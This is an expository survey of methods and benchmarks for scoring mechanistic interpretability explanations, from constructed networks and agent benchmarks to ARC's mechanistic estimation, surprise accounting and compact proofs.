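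Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more natural by training a projection that compresses the activations into fewer coordinates. The fraction network still worked with 6 coordinates instead of 14. A network for sorting numbers kept almost perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The original gave each possible target position its own coordinate, while the compressed network seemed to store the target position as a single number. The program therefore no longer described the network exactly, even though the answers were still almost always right. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum requirement.

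### Retraining the network and keeping the key

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trains new transformers to follow the compiled mechanism. Nearly all of its 86 small models follow RASP programs, and the rest follow a simplified version of the circuit for Mary and John. Each layer has up to four attention heads, usually more than the program needs. The researchers randomly choose which head should do the compiled head's job, and the spare heads should do nothing.

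Interchange interventions, which earlier served to test an explanation, here serve to train the network. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the compiled network, $\mathcal{L}$ the new one, $V$ a component of $\mathcal{H}$ and $\Pi(V)$ its counterpart in $\mathcal{L}$. $\mathrm{Int}(\mathcal{M}, b, s, V)$ is the output of network $\mathcal{M}$ on base input $b$ when $V$ takes its value from source input $s$. Training makes two sums small:

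$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathrm{Int}(\mathcal{H}, b, s, V),\ \mathrm{Int}(\mathcal{L}, b, s, \Pi(V))\Big)$$

$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(y_b,\ \mathrm{Int}(\mathcal{L}, b, s, U)\Big)$$

Here $U$ is any component of the new network without a counterpart, and $y_b$ is the correct output for $b$. Suppose the base is "x a c x" and the source is "a a c x". Swapping the MLP that marks the x's must change the last fraction from 1/2 to 1/4, as it does in the compiled network. Swapping a head without a counterpart must leave it at 1/2.

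Earlier work used only the first sum. Gupta and colleagues found that spare components still affected the output in models trained this way, so the supposed circuit was incomplete. They trained every model with both sums until it passed all swaps of both kinds on the validation data.

This answer key is less certain than Tracr's because it rests on tests. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with averages, only the components in the circuit had an effect, as they should. When they replaced activations with zeros, other components had an effect too. They accept that the circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers distrust zero ablation. In addition, components outside the circuit need to be inactive only on inputs from the task, not on other inputs.

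In exchange, the models look more natural. In the network for the running fraction, the weights Gupta and colleagues plotted had nearly the same distribution as those of an ordinarily trained network. ACDC, which finds circuits by testing connections with interventions, also behaved on ordinary networks more as it did on the retrained networks than as it did on the compiled ones. But every model is tiny and does only one thing. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes the models only as "claimed to be more realistic".

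With a known circuit, a scorer can check a submitted ranking of connections directly. Gupta and colleagues use the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a random connection $e^{+}$ from the true circuit gets a higher score $q$ than a random connection $e^{-}$ from outside it (ties count half):

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(q(e^{+}) > q(e^{-})\big)$$

Guessing scores 0.5. ACDC clearly beat mask learning applied to whole components, a difference not found in earlier comparisons on published circuits. ACDC and attribution patching with integrated gradients were statistically indistinguishable, but plain attribution patching did badly.

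The last result may reflect the models more than the method. Attribution patching relies on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfection. On GPT-2 small, the same kind of method gets nearly the best distance score in MIB. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on these simple models will not give faithful results on large ones. That would hold if the models were only easier than natural ones, but the small gradients suggest that they are also harder in an artificial way.

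### Grading agents against built-in roles

AgenticInterpBench, which asks for role tags and notes, adds written answers to InterpBench. To write these answers, Khan and colleagues traced each trained component back to the RASP variable it should compute, then wrote its tag and note by hand. They left out the two Mary-and-John tasks because agents might remember that circuit. The remaining 84 circuits have about two components each, and the largest has ten.

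| Tag | Type of component | Role | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | MLP | Transforms the value at each position | 72 |
| Combiner | MLP | Merges two or more signals | 33 |
| Indicator | MLP | Detects whether a token has some property | 15 |
| Aggregator | Attention head | Summarises several positions, for example by counting | 32 |
| Router | Attention head | Copies content from one position to another | 11 |

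Each tag applies to only one type of component, so the type alone is often enough to guess the tag. A rule that calls every MLP a mapper and every attention head an aggregator, without using anything from inside the networks, is right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%.

Khan and colleagues tested an agent, HyVE, running it on four different language models. The agent gets the circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, it inspects the activations, forms a hypothesis, designs an intervention to test it and runs the code. If the result contradicts the hypothesis, the agent tries again, making at most three attempts in total. It sees the list of tags only at the end.

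A program can check the tags, but the notes and the description of the whole task need a judge. Two LLMs, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each give every note 0, 1 or 2 points and mark the task description right or wrong. The benchmark keeps the lower of the two scores because Khan and colleagues consider undeserved credit for a false mechanism worse than a harsh mark for an incomplete one. Keeping the lower score also limits favouritism, because both judges are among the models under test. Each judge gave its own task descriptions slightly higher marks than the other judge did (73% against 67% for GPT-5.4, and 90% against 85% for Gemini), but both ranked the four models in the same order.

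To check the judges, two people graded all four agents' answers for 17 components without knowing which model had written them. Khan and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The figures for the notes use a weighted version that treats a one-point difference as milder than a two-point difference. Agreement between the two people was 0.83 on the notes and 0.96 on the task descriptions. Agreement between the lower human score and the lower LLM score was 0.76 and 0.80, respectively, so the LLM judges are a reasonable substitute here.

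| Model behind the agent | Correct tags | Quality of notes (0 to 1) | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tag scores are not impressive compared with the 64% from the simple rule, and Qwen's is hardly better than doing no analysis. The differences between the models are much clearer in the notes.

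On the 17 components, the three commercial models' hypotheses almost always followed from their observations, scoring 1.94 out of 2 on average. Testing the hypotheses was harder. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments (1.71 out of 2, compared with 1.24 for Claude), but nearly half of its code crashed, while Claude's weaker experiments usually ran. The agents gave arrays the wrong shape, misused library functions and miscounted positions because of the marker at the start of the text. In a network that flags spam words, one agent hypothesized that an MLP collects features from earlier tokens, which an MLP cannot do by itself. It then planned an experiment that didn't test this hypothesis.

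An agent can get most of its marks without testing anything, which is a problem for the benchmark. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, correct task descriptions fell from 83% to 69% for Gemini, from 75% to 65% for Claude and from 63% to 60% for GPT-5.4. They also gave Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, 31 of the tasks with no prescribed procedure. It described the task correctly as often as HyVE did with the same model (77%), although it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 4 cases it worked out the task from the examples without ever loading the network.

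The key may also be wrong about details. For the running-fraction network, an agent wrote that the attention head attends mostly to the x's and so encodes their share. It got 1 point out of 2 because the head in the RASP program attends equally to all earlier positions. But the retraining only constrains what happens when someone swaps the head's output, so the new head doesn't have to attend as the program's head does. Later layers could also recover the fraction from the output of a head that favours x's. The agent may therefore have described the network correctly, even though its answer didn't match the program.

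InterpBench's models and their circuits are public and could be memorized, so a hidden test would need new ones. Benchmark builders can always write new programs and train models to implement them. GPT-4 wrote 26 of InterpBench's programs, and training a model usually takes between one and eight hours on a single graphics card.

### Training on a secret rule

Another approach is to fix only the labels and let ordinary training produce the mechanism. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* reviews two public challenges in which Casper trained small networks on secret rules and asked people to recover the rules as pseudocode. He chose the networks and tasks himself because he worried that researchers were picking ones on which their methods happened to work.

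The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes that had nothing to do with the digits. Its labels depended on the distance between an image $u$ and one hidden image $v$, added up over the pixels:

$$d(u,v) = \sum_i |u_i - v_i|$$

Images at a small or large distance from the hidden image got the label 1, and those at a medium distance got 0. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found that the layer before the output had learned detectors for the hidden image and "anti-detectors", presumably for images very unlike it. The network labelled an image 1 if it activated either kind. They supported this account with causal scrubbing, which Casper considered their most compelling evidence. The network's mechanism matched the labelling rule, and the solvers recovered both.

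The second network, a one-layer transformer, sorted pairs of numbers $(x, y)$ by a much stranger rule. It starts a total at 0 and changes it in four steps:

1. Add 3 if $x^2 < 200\sqrt{y}$.
2. Subtract 2 if $y^2 < 600\sqrt{x}$.
3. Round $x^{1.5}$ down, take the remainder after division by 8, subtract 5, and add the result.
4. Add 5.5 if $y < 133 - x$ and the total is now below −3.

The label is 0 if the total is negative and 1 otherwise. For $x=4$ and $y=9$, the total goes from 0 to 3, to 1, to −4 and finally to 1.5, so the label is 1.

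Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not recover this rule, and argued that recovering it from the network was infeasible because the network had not learned it. The embeddings, which turn each number into activations, did almost all of the computation, while the MLP computed a simple function and attention contributed very little. The network seemed to label a pair by interpolating from nearby pairs. Casper accepted this explanation as a solution "with an asterisk", although it did not account for why the network's mistakes lay near the curved boundaries between the two classes.

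A program that compared submissions with the secret rule would have marked this submission wrong. Casper's key was certainly correct about the labels, but the labels don't determine the mechanism, so a correct explanation can disagree with the key. A submission can also match the key without using any interpretability. After Casper published the hidden image as a hint for the first challenge, one person found the rule just by trying inputs. A scorer checking for the rule would have given that person full marks.

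Such networks are more natural than the ones in InterpBench, since nobody forces a mechanism on them, but they are still toys. Contestants can't answer from memory until someone publishes the rule, but publishing it spoils that network for later contests. Casper planned to move on to trojans, which are responses planted in a network and set off by a particular trigger. Contestants would have to find four secret triggers in a network that classifies photographs. This network would be more realistic and the answer key would still be certain, but a trigger is again a fact about inputs and outputs, so a contestant may find it without knowing which components respond to it.

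### Borrowing published explanations

Natural language models come with no answer key, so Haklay and colleagues checked whether their agent reached the same conclusions as six published circuit analyses. Two concern sentences like the one about Mary and John, in GPT-2 small and in the similar-sized Pythia-160M. In the other four, a model names a year later than a given one, completes an acronym, recalls an object's colour, or keeps track of which object is in which box. The original researchers had sorted the components into groups by function. An LLM judge, GPT-5, read the agent's description of a component and chose the published group that best matched the description.

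The agent matched the published groups fairly often, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in a single step. Some disagreements turned out to come from problems in the answer key. In Pythia-160M, the published analysis calls one head a "previous-token" head, but the agent did not consistently see it attend to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues then ran the head on 150 ordinary texts, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label might still fairly describe what the head does in the original task, but the published analysis does not make the label's limits clear.

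The circuit for objects in boxes has a similar problem on a larger scale. It includes 40 "value fetcher" heads, which supposedly attend to the right object and copy it. On 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 attended most strongly to the right object more than half the time. One head did so in 17% of cases, and in 66% its output favoured a wrong object from the same text. An agent could lose marks for describing such a head accurately.

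### Recalling the answer

Another weakness of published keys is that language models have been trained on them. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind their agent, about the Mary-and-John circuit. Without running any experiments, it listed the groups of heads, what each group does, and many of the heads by layer and number. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled much of the circuit.

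The agent's work showed no sign of this. It never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and still made mistakes. When asked, Claude did not recognise the task with the boxes, but it guessed an algorithm broadly similar to the published one from an example alone. Informed guessing could therefore also work on a new circuit with an obvious division of labour.

To see how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted its evidence. They mixed each experimental result with a randomly shuffled copy of itself:

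$$\text{result shown} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{real result} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

When $\alpha$ is 0, the agent sees the real result, and when $\alpha$ is 1, it sees only noise. Its accuracy on the Mary-and-John circuit fell substantially once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, so it was not simply reciting the answer. At lower levels, its accuracy hardly changed. Suppose a head puts 0.87 of its attention on one name. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the agent sees about 0.35 on that name and about 0.52 on some random token, so in any one sentence the random token appears to get more attention than the name. The experiment cannot show whether the agent recovered the pattern by comparing many sentences, since the random token changes each time, or filled it in from memory.

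Published circuits are the worst available answer keys for a contest among AI agents. They describe real language models, but their labels are uncertain and the agents may already know them.

### Swapping weights between heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no key. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged. They exchange the parts that determine where two heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ attend (QK), then separately the parts that determine what they write (OV). After each exchange they compare the model's predictions for the next token with its original ones, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical predictions and grows as they differ. The distance between the heads is:

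$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{QK}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

The scorer can then check whether the heads that an agent put in the same group really are close together. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The silhouette score is the average over all heads of

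$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The silhouette score lies between −1 and 1, and a positive score means that heads are on the whole closer to their own group than to other groups. The last column below gives Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if the agent's groupings with higher silhouette scores always agree better with the published groupings, and 0 if score and agreement are unrelated.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | $\tau$ |
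|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

Published groups score higher than random ones in every task, so the measure detects something real. The agent's average score falls between the two, though in three tasks its best run beats the published groups. In Pythia-160M, the measure has almost no relation to agreement with the published groups. This is also the circuit with the doubtful previous-token head, so both the measure and the answer key are suspect.

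The measure could help someone choose among several runs of an agent, but it does not score an explanation. It depends only on which heads are grouped together, so an agent could call every name mover a "punctuation head" without affecting its score. Two heads that hardly affect the output would also seem close regardless of what they do, because exchanging them changes little. Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept.

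### From constructed networks to Llama-3-8B

The artificiality of constructed networks would matter less if agents that do well on them also did well on natural networks. Khan and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B as it adds three numbers, $A+B+C$. They started from a circuit published after the reported end of the agents' training data, so the agents are unlikely to have memorized the answers. The published circuit did not specify a role for every component, so they worked out the roles of ten components by hand, using interventions on 99 sums that the model gets right.

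Three attention heads each carry one of the numbers to the last position, where the model gives its answer. Ablating the head for $A$ cuts accuracy from 100% to 19%. Two more heads are backups for $C$. Removing one of these from the full model doesn't reduce accuracy, but removing it once the main head for $C$ and the other backup are gone cuts accuracy from 41% to 12%. Of the three MLP layers on the list, one matters for the sum, though it showed no clear sign of an intermediate total such as $A+B$. The other two, along with two late attention heads, are decoys that Khan and colleagues included. Their outputs point towards the right answer, but removing any one of them makes almost no difference.

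Three people rated the agents' descriptions of the ten components, and the majority decided:

| Model behind the agent | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Quality of notes on constructed networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.59 |

Gemini wrote the best notes on the constructed networks and by far the worst on the natural circuit. According to Khan and colleagues, it often took a signal that resembled the answer as proof that the component produced the answer. This habit probably causes few errors on the constructed networks, because the retraining there penalises spare components that affect the output, and every component on the agent's list has a real role. The natural circuit has decoys and backups, so an agent has to ablate components, sometimes several at once, to learn what they contribute.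 Claude first took one of the backups for a main carrier of $C$, found that removing it changed nothing, and then tested it with the other two heads removed.

Ten components from one circuit is a small sample, and the answer key is again a human analysis, although a more careful one than most. But the gap between Claude and Gemini is too large to dismiss, so a ranking on AgenticInterpBench is weak evidence about how agents will rank on natural models. Constructed networks could be better preparation if they had these complications too. A benchmark builder could write a program with a backup route, train a network to follow it, and include on the list some components that carry the answer without using it. The key would still be known, and an agent that never tests its hypotheses would lose marks.

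## Can an explanation be scored when nobody knows the right answer?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes judging an explanation by what it lets someone compute about the network, such as how often the network is right. A scorer can check that quantity without knowing how the network works.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a January 2026 post about a collection of tiny networks, treats an explanation of a model as a mechanistic estimate of the loss the model was trained to minimise. The post mostly estimates accuracy instead, which is closely related and easier to picture. An estimate is mechanistic if it follows deductively from the network's structure. Running the network on a thousand inputs and counting the correct answers gives an inductive estimate, because it assumes, without giving a reason, that other inputs will turn out similarly.

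A deduction can be worthless. For example, if a network has to choose between ten numbers, anyone can deduce an accuracy of 10% without looking at its weights. ARC therefore uses two measures of quality.

### Squared error at equal cost

The simpler measure compares the estimate with sampling. Suppose that a network is right 95% of the time. Each sampled run is either right or wrong, with a variance of $0.95 \times 0.05$, and averaging over independent runs divides the variance by their number. For 10,000 runs, the expected squared error is

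$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{10{,}000} = 4.75 \times 10^{-6}$$

or 4.75 in a million, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.22 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate that takes as much computation as 10,000 runs must have a smaller squared error than this. An answer of 94.9% would be good enough (1 in a million), but 95.3% would not (9 in a million). The crude estimate of 10% has a squared error of 0.72, so even a single sampled run does better on average.

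The scorer finds the true value by sampling with a far larger budget than any submission has. For example, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) used about 17 billion samples to find the true averages.

An estimate for one network may be close by luck, and a program that always prints "95%" would score very well on the network above. ARC therefore averages the squared error over many networks. Ideally these come from separate training runs, but it takes less compute to train one network and make variants of it, each time adding enough random noise to its weights to change its accuracy considerably.

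### Counting surprises

The other measure, surprise accounting, asks how much of a coincidence the network's behaviour still seems once someone has the explanation. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the formula:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

Both parts are measured in bits. An event with probability $p$ of happening by chance carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a correctly guessed coin toss carries one. The first part counts everything in the explanation that could have been different, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation.

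ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each of these outputs is a coin toss that happened to come up TRUE, which makes 256 bits. Each row of the table adds an observation to the row above:

| Observation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
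|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three times in four | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last step of the explanation is that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite answers. One half is therefore always TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

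A longer explanation lowers the total only if it removes more bits of surprise than it adds in length. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to state and at first saves only 15.08. A table listing all 256 outputs would leave nothing unexplained but would take 256 bits to state, so it is no better than no explanation. ARC does accept a lookup table when a network has merely memorised facts and no other explanation has a lower total.

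ARC also uses the measure to define full understanding. Somebody fully understands a network when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. ARC had generated one half of the circuit at random and made the other by negating it, so there was no further pattern to find. For a trained network, the amount of optimisation is harder to determine, but it can't exceed the number of bits in the weights.

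### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

AlgZoo contains recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, which ARC trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Such a network reads one number $x_t$ at a time and updates a short list of activations $h$, called the hidden state:

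$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t\right), \qquad \text{logits} = W^{oh} h_n$$

Here $n$ is the length of the sequence, and the position with the largest logit is the network's answer.

The smallest network that ARC works through reads two numbers, has two activations and 10 parameters, and makes about one mistake in 13,000. A version that ARC built by hand shows the idea. After it reads both numbers, one activation holds $x_1 - x_0$ and the other holds $x_0 - x_1$, with the negative one set to zero. On the sequence 3, 1, the hidden state is first (3, 0) and then (0, 2), and the output weights then give the higher score to the second position, where the smaller number is.

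The trained weights only approximate this. ARC showed that the difference between the two logits always has the form $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, with different positive coefficients in each of six wedge-shaped regions of the plane of inputs. In four regions, the network answers correctly as long as the right coefficient is the larger one. In the other two, the coefficients have to be almost equal, and they agree to within about one part in $2^{11}$. The network therefore errs only in thin slivers beside the line $x_0 = x_1$, which contain about one input in $2\pi \times 2^{11} \approx 13{,}000$, very close to the measured error rate. This calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to get as close.

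The surprise comes to about 40 bits. Checking the signs of the 10 weights, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1, accounts for 14 of these bits. Comparing the coefficients in the four easy regions adds 4, and the two near-equalities add 11 each. ARC thinks training plausibly needed about this much optimisation, so it considers the network fully understood.

This method checks the regions one by one, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the calculation. For the 32-parameter network, which takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights. Its estimates are roughly as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation, and ARC thinks it more or less understands the network.

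The network with 432 parameters has 16 activations, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found a group of activations that keep track of maximums. At each step, neuron 2 is set to the sum of the old values of neurons 2 and 4, and neuron 4 is set to the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum. On the sequence 3, 1, 5, neuron 2 ends at 3, the maximum before the last number, and neuron 4 ends at 2, the amount by which 5 exceeds it. Other neurons use these two to compute the maximum of all the numbers but one. This helps because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest number. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten of these maximums with 22 neurons and is right 99% of the time.

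But this did not produce a good estimate for the trained network. ARC had used the simple connections of five neurons, while most of the other eleven have denser ones. It could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its handmade network. All the descriptions were also approximate, and ARC had no account of how the errors add up. ARC calls finding an estimate as good as sampling a "formidable research challenge" and has invited others to try.

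Keane, a reader who studied an AlgZoo network, reported that the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads its input, and that the output weights turn the angle on the spiral into a position. This description is informative, but it isn't an estimate of accuracy.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that a sufficiently good explanation always exists. ARC's *Competing with sampling* calls this the matching sampling principle. Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with architecture $M$ and weights $\theta$. The input has two parts, a context $c$ that sets the question and a part $x$ over which the estimator has to average. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$, and every choice of weights has an explanation $\pi$, at most a constant factor longer than the weights, such that for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$:

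1. The estimator runs in time $O\left(\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)/\varepsilon^2\right)$, which is the cost of $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network.
2. Its error is no worse than that of sampling, on average over random contexts:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

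3. The estimator is mechanistic.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the estimator has as much time as 10,000 runs take, as in the example above.

The context $c$ prevents the explanation from stating the right answer for the estimator to repeat, which was possible in an earlier version without $c$. With a random question, a short explanation has to describe something that helps with most questions. Contest organisers could use the same defence by asking each submission for many quantities that they choose after the submission is frozen.

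The principle isn't fully formal because its third condition has no formal definition. ARC illustrates the condition with a network that takes $n$-bit inputs. Suppose the explanation gives no reason to expect an average output other than 0, and the estimator then finds an output of 1 on each of the hundred inputs it tries. It should return $100/2^n$, because it has outputs for only those hundred inputs, whereas a sampler would return 1. A scorer can measure a submission's time and error, but has no comparable test for whether the answer came from deduction.

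ARC's argument for the principle starts from a circuit with 100 true-or-false inputs. A simple calculation predicts that the output is TRUE half the time, but the real figure is 49%. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. Since a gap that large could not arise by chance, something in the circuit must account for it. Perhaps several gates share inputs, and the explanation can include the resulting correlations. Or perhaps only ten inputs matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations give TRUE. The explanation then only needs to identify those ten, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations in less time than the sampler takes. The argument makes the conjecture plausible, but it assumes that any structure in a network has a short description.

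An explanation may exist but be impossible to find, so ARC has a stronger version in which a second algorithm tracks the network's training and builds the explanation alongside it. This algorithm takes at most a constant factor longer than the training.

Wu and colleagues proved a special case for MLPs with random weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, as the width $n$ grows. For these networks, a mechanistic method matches sampling up to a constant factor. If the required squared error is of order $1/n^2$ or smaller, an improved version takes about $1/n$ as long as sampling.

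The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and summarizes the activations one layer at a time. Each summary consists of cumulants, which are the averages, the variances and covariances, and higher-order terms that measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution. Keeping cumulants up to order $K$ gives a squared error of order $1/n^K$, so more computation gives a better estimate.

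In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they included fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling in very deep networks, or in narrow ones as the tolerance shrinks.

These results have little bearing on explanations so far, because a network with random weights has learned nothing and $\pi$ can be empty. Trained networks are harder. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the small network learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees apply only to random weights. ARC has also reported partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.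 The general principle remains a bold conjecture. Wu and colleagues point out that, if true, it would let someone estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without playing any games.

### Proofs in place of estimates

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some number $b$, whereas an estimate could be too high or too low. The paper scores the proof by its tightness, which is $b$ divided by the true accuracy, and by its length, which it approximates by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute $b$.

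They trained 151 transformers with one attention head to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The mechanism is simple. The head pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into 102 ways of proving a bound, which use it to different degrees. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for some of them:

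| Proof | Proved accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every possible input | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | $2^{25}$ |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| The same, without a trick for bounding sums | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ |
| Also simplify the path that bypasses the head | 63.3% | $2^{21}$ |
| The same, with a cruder bound on what the simplification omits | 0.0003% | $2^{21}$ |

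The first proof treats the network as a black box and tries all 16.8 million inputs. The second is about four million times shorter. It relies on the mathematical fact that if these networks are right on certain simpler sequences made from the same numbers, they are also right on the original sequence.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this approach for any explanation that describes causes inside a network, because the approach rewards both accuracy and simplicity. The paper also cites two later works on the method, from 2024 and 2025.

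Gross and colleagues describe such a proof as a "pessimal ablation". The result of an ordinary ablation depends heavily on the replacement values. A proof has to allow for the values that would do the most damage, so an author can't benefit from choosing convenient ones.

The shorter proofs about this network also used more knowledge of its mechanism. Among proofs based on the assumption that attention depends only on the size of each number, the bound was generally tighter for networks that fit the assumption better. Tightness therefore reflects faithfulness to some extent, but even for the proof method with the clearest trend, this fit accounted for only 41% of the variation in tightness.

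The main obstacle is small errors with no pattern. A simplified description of each weight matrix introduces small errors, which mostly cancel or stay small in the real network. A proof has to assume the worst combination of errors unless it can show why that combination doesn't occur. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix behind the head's attention separately, the guaranteed limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. Their network had a single layer, and they suspect that in many deeper networks there is no short explanation for why the errors don't build up.

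ARC supported this work but, for this reason, considers proofs unworkable for large networks. It prefers to assume that leftover errors are unrelated until someone points out a pattern. Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) applied this approach to the same task, estimating the average probability that a model gives to the correct maximum. ARC reports that the estimates were much closer to the truth than the proved bounds, but the estimates come with no guarantee, and an overlooked pattern could make them too optimistic.

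Surprise accounting also avoids a difficulty in ranking proofs. Nobody can say in general whether a proof of 95% in $2^{25}$ operations is better than one of 70% in $2^{21}$. The two parts of total surprise play similar roles to a proof's length and tightness, but both are measured in bits, so they can be added. But people still have to decide what counts as a separate check in an explanation, and a contest would need rules for that.

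### Good estimates that nobody understands

A good estimate doesn't necessarily help people understand the network. Someone can use a random network's cumulants to predict its average output without learning what any neuron is for. ARC accepts this. It expects explanations of large networks to be as long and as incomprehensible as the weights, and it wants an algorithm to read them, not a person. ARC says its approach is "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

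Its defence is that the estimates would be useful anyway, especially for rare disasters. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. The combined probability is $10^{-18}$, so sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to find one catastrophe. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

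Wu and colleagues tested a milder case on random networks with a budget equal to 5,695 sampled runs. For events about a hundred times rarer than one in 5,695, their mechanistic estimates had a relative error below 30%, while sampling did worse than guessing zero. This accuracy is a good reason to want mechanistic estimates, but it does not help someone who wants to know which components to change. A contest for explanations that people can use would therefore need another test.

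A good estimate can also come from a false explanation. The adding network could be explained as first computing $a+b$ or as first computing $b+c$. Both explanations imply that it is always right, so both would get full marks for predicting its accuracy. The proposal does not require the estimator to check that an explanation is true. Adding noise to the weights should help tell the two apart, since a damaged network's mistakes depend on what it computes first. An interchange intervention tests the difference more directly.

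### True explanations that give poor estimates

A correct explanation can also score poorly if the mathematics applied to it is weak. ARC's description of neurons 2 and 4 in the 432-parameter network seems at least approximately correct, but it doesn't lead to a competitive estimate of accuracy. In the experiment of Gross and colleagues, a better way of bounding the leftovers raised the proved accuracy from almost nothing to 63.3%, using the same simplification of the network.

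ARC considers such an explanation incomplete. Someone who can't say how large the combined effect of the approximations is doesn't yet know why the network is right 95.3% of the time and not 80%. That is a fair standard for full understanding but harsh on partial progress, since a researcher who correctly describes five of sixteen neurons may get no more credit than one who describes none. Surprise accounting gives more credit for partial progress, because a true pattern can lower the total even if it explains very little by itself, as the pattern of NOT gates did in the circuit.

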